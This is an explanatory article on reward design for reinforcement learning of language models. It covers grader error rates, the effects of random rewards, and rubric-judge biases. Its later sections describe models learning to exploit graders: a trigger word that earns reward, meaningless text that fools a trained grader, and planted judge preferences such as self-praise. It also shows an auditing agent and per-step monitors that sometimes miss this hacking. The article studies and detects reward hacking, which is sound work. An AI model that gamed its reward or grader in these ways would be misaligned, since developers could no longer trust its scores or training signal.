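Suppose two of eight responses are correct and the grader accepts both. Each gets an advantage of 1.73, and the other six get −0.58. If the grader wrongly rejects one of the two, that response gets an advantage of −0.38 and training discourages it. If it rejects both, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

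Combining correctness with a length penalty brings back the problem of choosing weights. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.1. On a hard question, a careful attempt that uses 5,000 tokens and succeeds 20% of the time averages 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. A 100-token guess that is right 2% of the time averages 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01, so guessing scores higher. On a question where the careful attempt succeeds 90% of the time, the same penalty is harmless.

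### A right answer rejected and a wrong one accepted

Suppose a grader accepts an answer if its text matches the key exactly, or if both are plain decimal numbers that differ by less than 0.01%. The key to one question is 1/2, and the model answers 0.5. The texts differ and 1/2 is not a plain decimal, so the grader rejects a correct answer. Another question asks for the number of possible arrangements. The key is 12,000 and the model answers 12,001. The difference is about 0.008%, which is within the tolerance meant for rounding, so the grader accepts a wrong answer.

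Real graders sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of grader errors, including an audit of a grader that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, point out that rules may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or 0.5π with 90°.

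### How often graders are wrong

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based graders on answers to questions from four mathematics datasets. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched those of human annotators on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers that the graders accepted were correct. But the graders accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60%. One grader also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve questions whose answers are harder to match.

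*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based grader had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The main causes of these errors were ordinary words in the model's answer or the answer key, formatting, and differences in notation. The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were wrong, which can be much higher than the share of correct answers that were rejected. If a model is right 80% of the time and the grader rejects 14% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, 36% of the rejections are wrong.

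A grader's settings also affect how many correct answers it accepts. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, all of which were mathematically equivalent to the answer key.

Tests for code more often make the opposite mistake, because a wrong program can pass if no test covers its error. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark about fixing real software, an automated search found a wrong repair that passed the tests. Stricter tests can reject correct programs. When a language model wrote replacement tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution. Even a computer-checked proof only shows that the formal statement is true, and that statement may differ from the intended one if a person mistranslated the problem.

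### Errors that slow learning and errors that ruin it

Let $\rho^-$ be the chance that a grader rejects a correct response, and $\rho^+$ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. If the errors are random, a correct response earns $1-\rho^-$ on average and an incorrect one earns $\rho^+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

In theory, the model learns at a rate proportional to $J$, the share of correct answers the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The model learns nothing if $J$ is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if $J$ is negative. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, one rule-based grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.90. A language model used as a grader rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a $J$ of about 0.50.

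Some models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for only 30% of the questions, although $J$ was still 0.4.

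Real graders that wrongly reject correct answers have moderately lowered the scores of the models trained with them. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based grader and raised its average score on six benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. When a small language model reconsidered each rejected answer, the score reached 57.3%. Xu and colleagues made a similar change and raised the average over four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, which they had built from hard-to-grade answers, and the average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong language-model grader matters most when answers are hard to check.

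Wrong acceptances are much more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a grader also accepted any response containing a certain word. Models trained with this grader ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. When the word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. Errors that a model can't trigger at will may do little harm. Training with one set of incomplete code tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed.

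A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show whether a model can exploit it. Huang and colleagues trained a language model for grading, which made it more accurate on such a set. When they used it as the reward, the model being trained began earning reward for meaningless text after about 450 iterations. The reward surged while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The scores from a different grading model, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout.

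### Improvement under a random reward

A model's improvement on a trustworthy benchmark may not be due to the reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialized for mathematics, with five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
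| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip, whatever the response | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward contained no information about correctness, but it produced most of the 29.1-point improvement that the correct reward did. The 7.7-point difference between them is a better estimate of what the correct reward added than the full 29.1 points, though the two effects may not be additive. Someone who had tried only the correct reward might have credited it with the whole improvement.

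The result depended on the model and the test. Among the ten models Shao and colleagues trained, the Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with most of the uninformative rewards. On AIME 2025, a contest held after developers had collected the models' training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did clearly better with the correct reward than with the other rewards, which changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

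### Why a coin flip might help

Random rewards favour no response on average, so in a 2026 revision Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. The limit doesn't restrict increases for a token at 0.85, because a 20% rise would take it to 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

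For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing solutions as computer code without running it. The model did this in 65% of its answers before training and over 90% afterwards. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. But if those two accuracies had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the overall score only to 60.9%, about half the gain from coin flips.

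In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the gains and argued that the model had memorized the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It never did so on a newer set of problems. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these, but random rewards did not.

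Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model did much worse with Qwen's standard chat format, so training may partly have taught it to cope with the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu challenge the starting scores in several papers, including this one, by comparing them with official or standardized results.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards improve Llama models too. If this is right, memorization can't explain all the gains. The paper also calculates that clipping is too weak to teach a model anything by itself. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on only two kinds of logic task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the gains to what the starting model can already do with the information in the prompt, since a random update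 sometimes reinforces useful behaviour.

The explanation is still unsettled, but a random reward is a useful baseline whichever account is right. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines, along with tests on several families of models. To run one, a researcher trains a second copy of the starting model with random rewards, keeps all other settings the same, and compares the two trained models on problems written after the starting model's training data ended. According to Gupta and Joshi, 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used a Qwen model. Huang and colleagues' rise from 41.0% to 55.0% also came from a Qwen model, so random rewards might have produced some of it. This doubt applies less to the 2.3-point difference between their two graders, because both runs began with the same model.

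### Planting a flaw in a written rubric

Essays and medical advice have no answer key, so developers can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria in plain language, and have another language model, the *judge*, score each response against it. The judge may also favour things that aren't in the rubric, such as a confident tone. Developers can't easily tell when the model being scored starts exploiting such a preference, because nobody has an exact measure of a response's quality.

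Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by planting a preference of their own:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score, and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, good wishes, self-praise and a fixed layout. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each feature, once on instruction-following tasks and once on health questions.

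In six of the eight runs, the biased score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 47.4. The damage sometimes did not show up on a general benchmark. The model trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a test of instruction following, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares responses, went from 10.3 to 10.5.

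Wang and colleagues dated the start of the hacking to the first training step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses that had the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The starting points ranged from step 68 to step 478. Features that tended to appear in good responses early in training usually led to hacking sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good responses.

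### Searching the training logs for the starting point

Wang and colleagues then built an auditing agent, a language model with tools, to find the starting point from saved records. For each step, the agent could read the prompts, responses, rubrics and biased scores, but not the clean scores or anything about the planted feature.

The agent compares responses from early and late in training and proposes a shortcut that could explain the change. It writes code to count how often the shortcut occurs, then narrows down the training step at which the count starts to rise. It also reads high-scoring responses. If the evidence rules out every shortcut it has proposed, it raises no alert.

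The table compares it with Claude Code (a general programming agent) running on Anthropic's Opus model, and with a monitor that judged each step separately.

| Task and planted feature | Start of hacking (range) | Auditing agent | Claude Code | Separate-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Instructions, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
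| Instructions, layout | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Health, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | Missed |
| Health, good wishes | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | Missed |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | Missed |

The auditing agent flagged the hacking within 16 steps of its onset in five runs. It was 82 steps late in the layout run, where the hacking developed so gradually that the thresholds gave onsets 142 steps apart. Claude Code flagged it 180 steps too early in that run. The separate-step monitor missed the hacking in all three health runs. A response full of good wishes may look normal by itself, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly every response has them.

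The comparison included only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure the rate of false alarms. Each run also had only one planted feature, whereas a real judge may have several overlapping preferences. The agent finds the starting point but doesn't correct the reward.

A better judge would not correct every rubric either. In a study of medical rubrics that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge increasingly gave credit for criteria that the responses had not met, while a strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's response to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric was misspecified, and the trained model had learned to satisfy it.

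### What carries over from robots and games

Measuring success separately from reward is just as necessary for language models. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's independent assessment showed that success was low despite high reward. Here too, stronger learners may exploit flaws that weaker ones don't. One of the experiment's graders accepted more than 20% of the meaningless answers in a separate test, but the model trained with it never exploited the weakness. The researchers suspect that the model wasn't capable enough.

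Repeating the same actions to collect more reward, as the CoastRunners boat did, is less of a concern because a typical grader gives one reward per response. Rewarding each step of reasoning could bring the problem back.

The largest difference is that a language model can often solve some of the tasks before reinforcement learning begins. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, so it could learn from a sparse reward, as the video model did on mazes. The designer can then leave out shaping terms and avoid the flaws they introduce.

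This advantage shrinks on harder questions, and a strict grader shrinks it further. Early in Xu and colleagues' training runs, the model gave no correct answer in eight attempts on 35% of the questions. The grader rejected some correct answers, which raised the share of questions with no accepted answer to 50%.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems had answers with many decimal places, and the model almost never matched one exactly. They therefore wrote a dense reward for an answer $a$ when the key is $b$:

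$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to $|b|$ to avoid division by zero.) If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,500 earns about 0.495. An exact answer earns about twice as much, so the reward isn't misspecified, but a model that learned only to estimate would earn nearly half the maximum reward without getting any answers exactly right.
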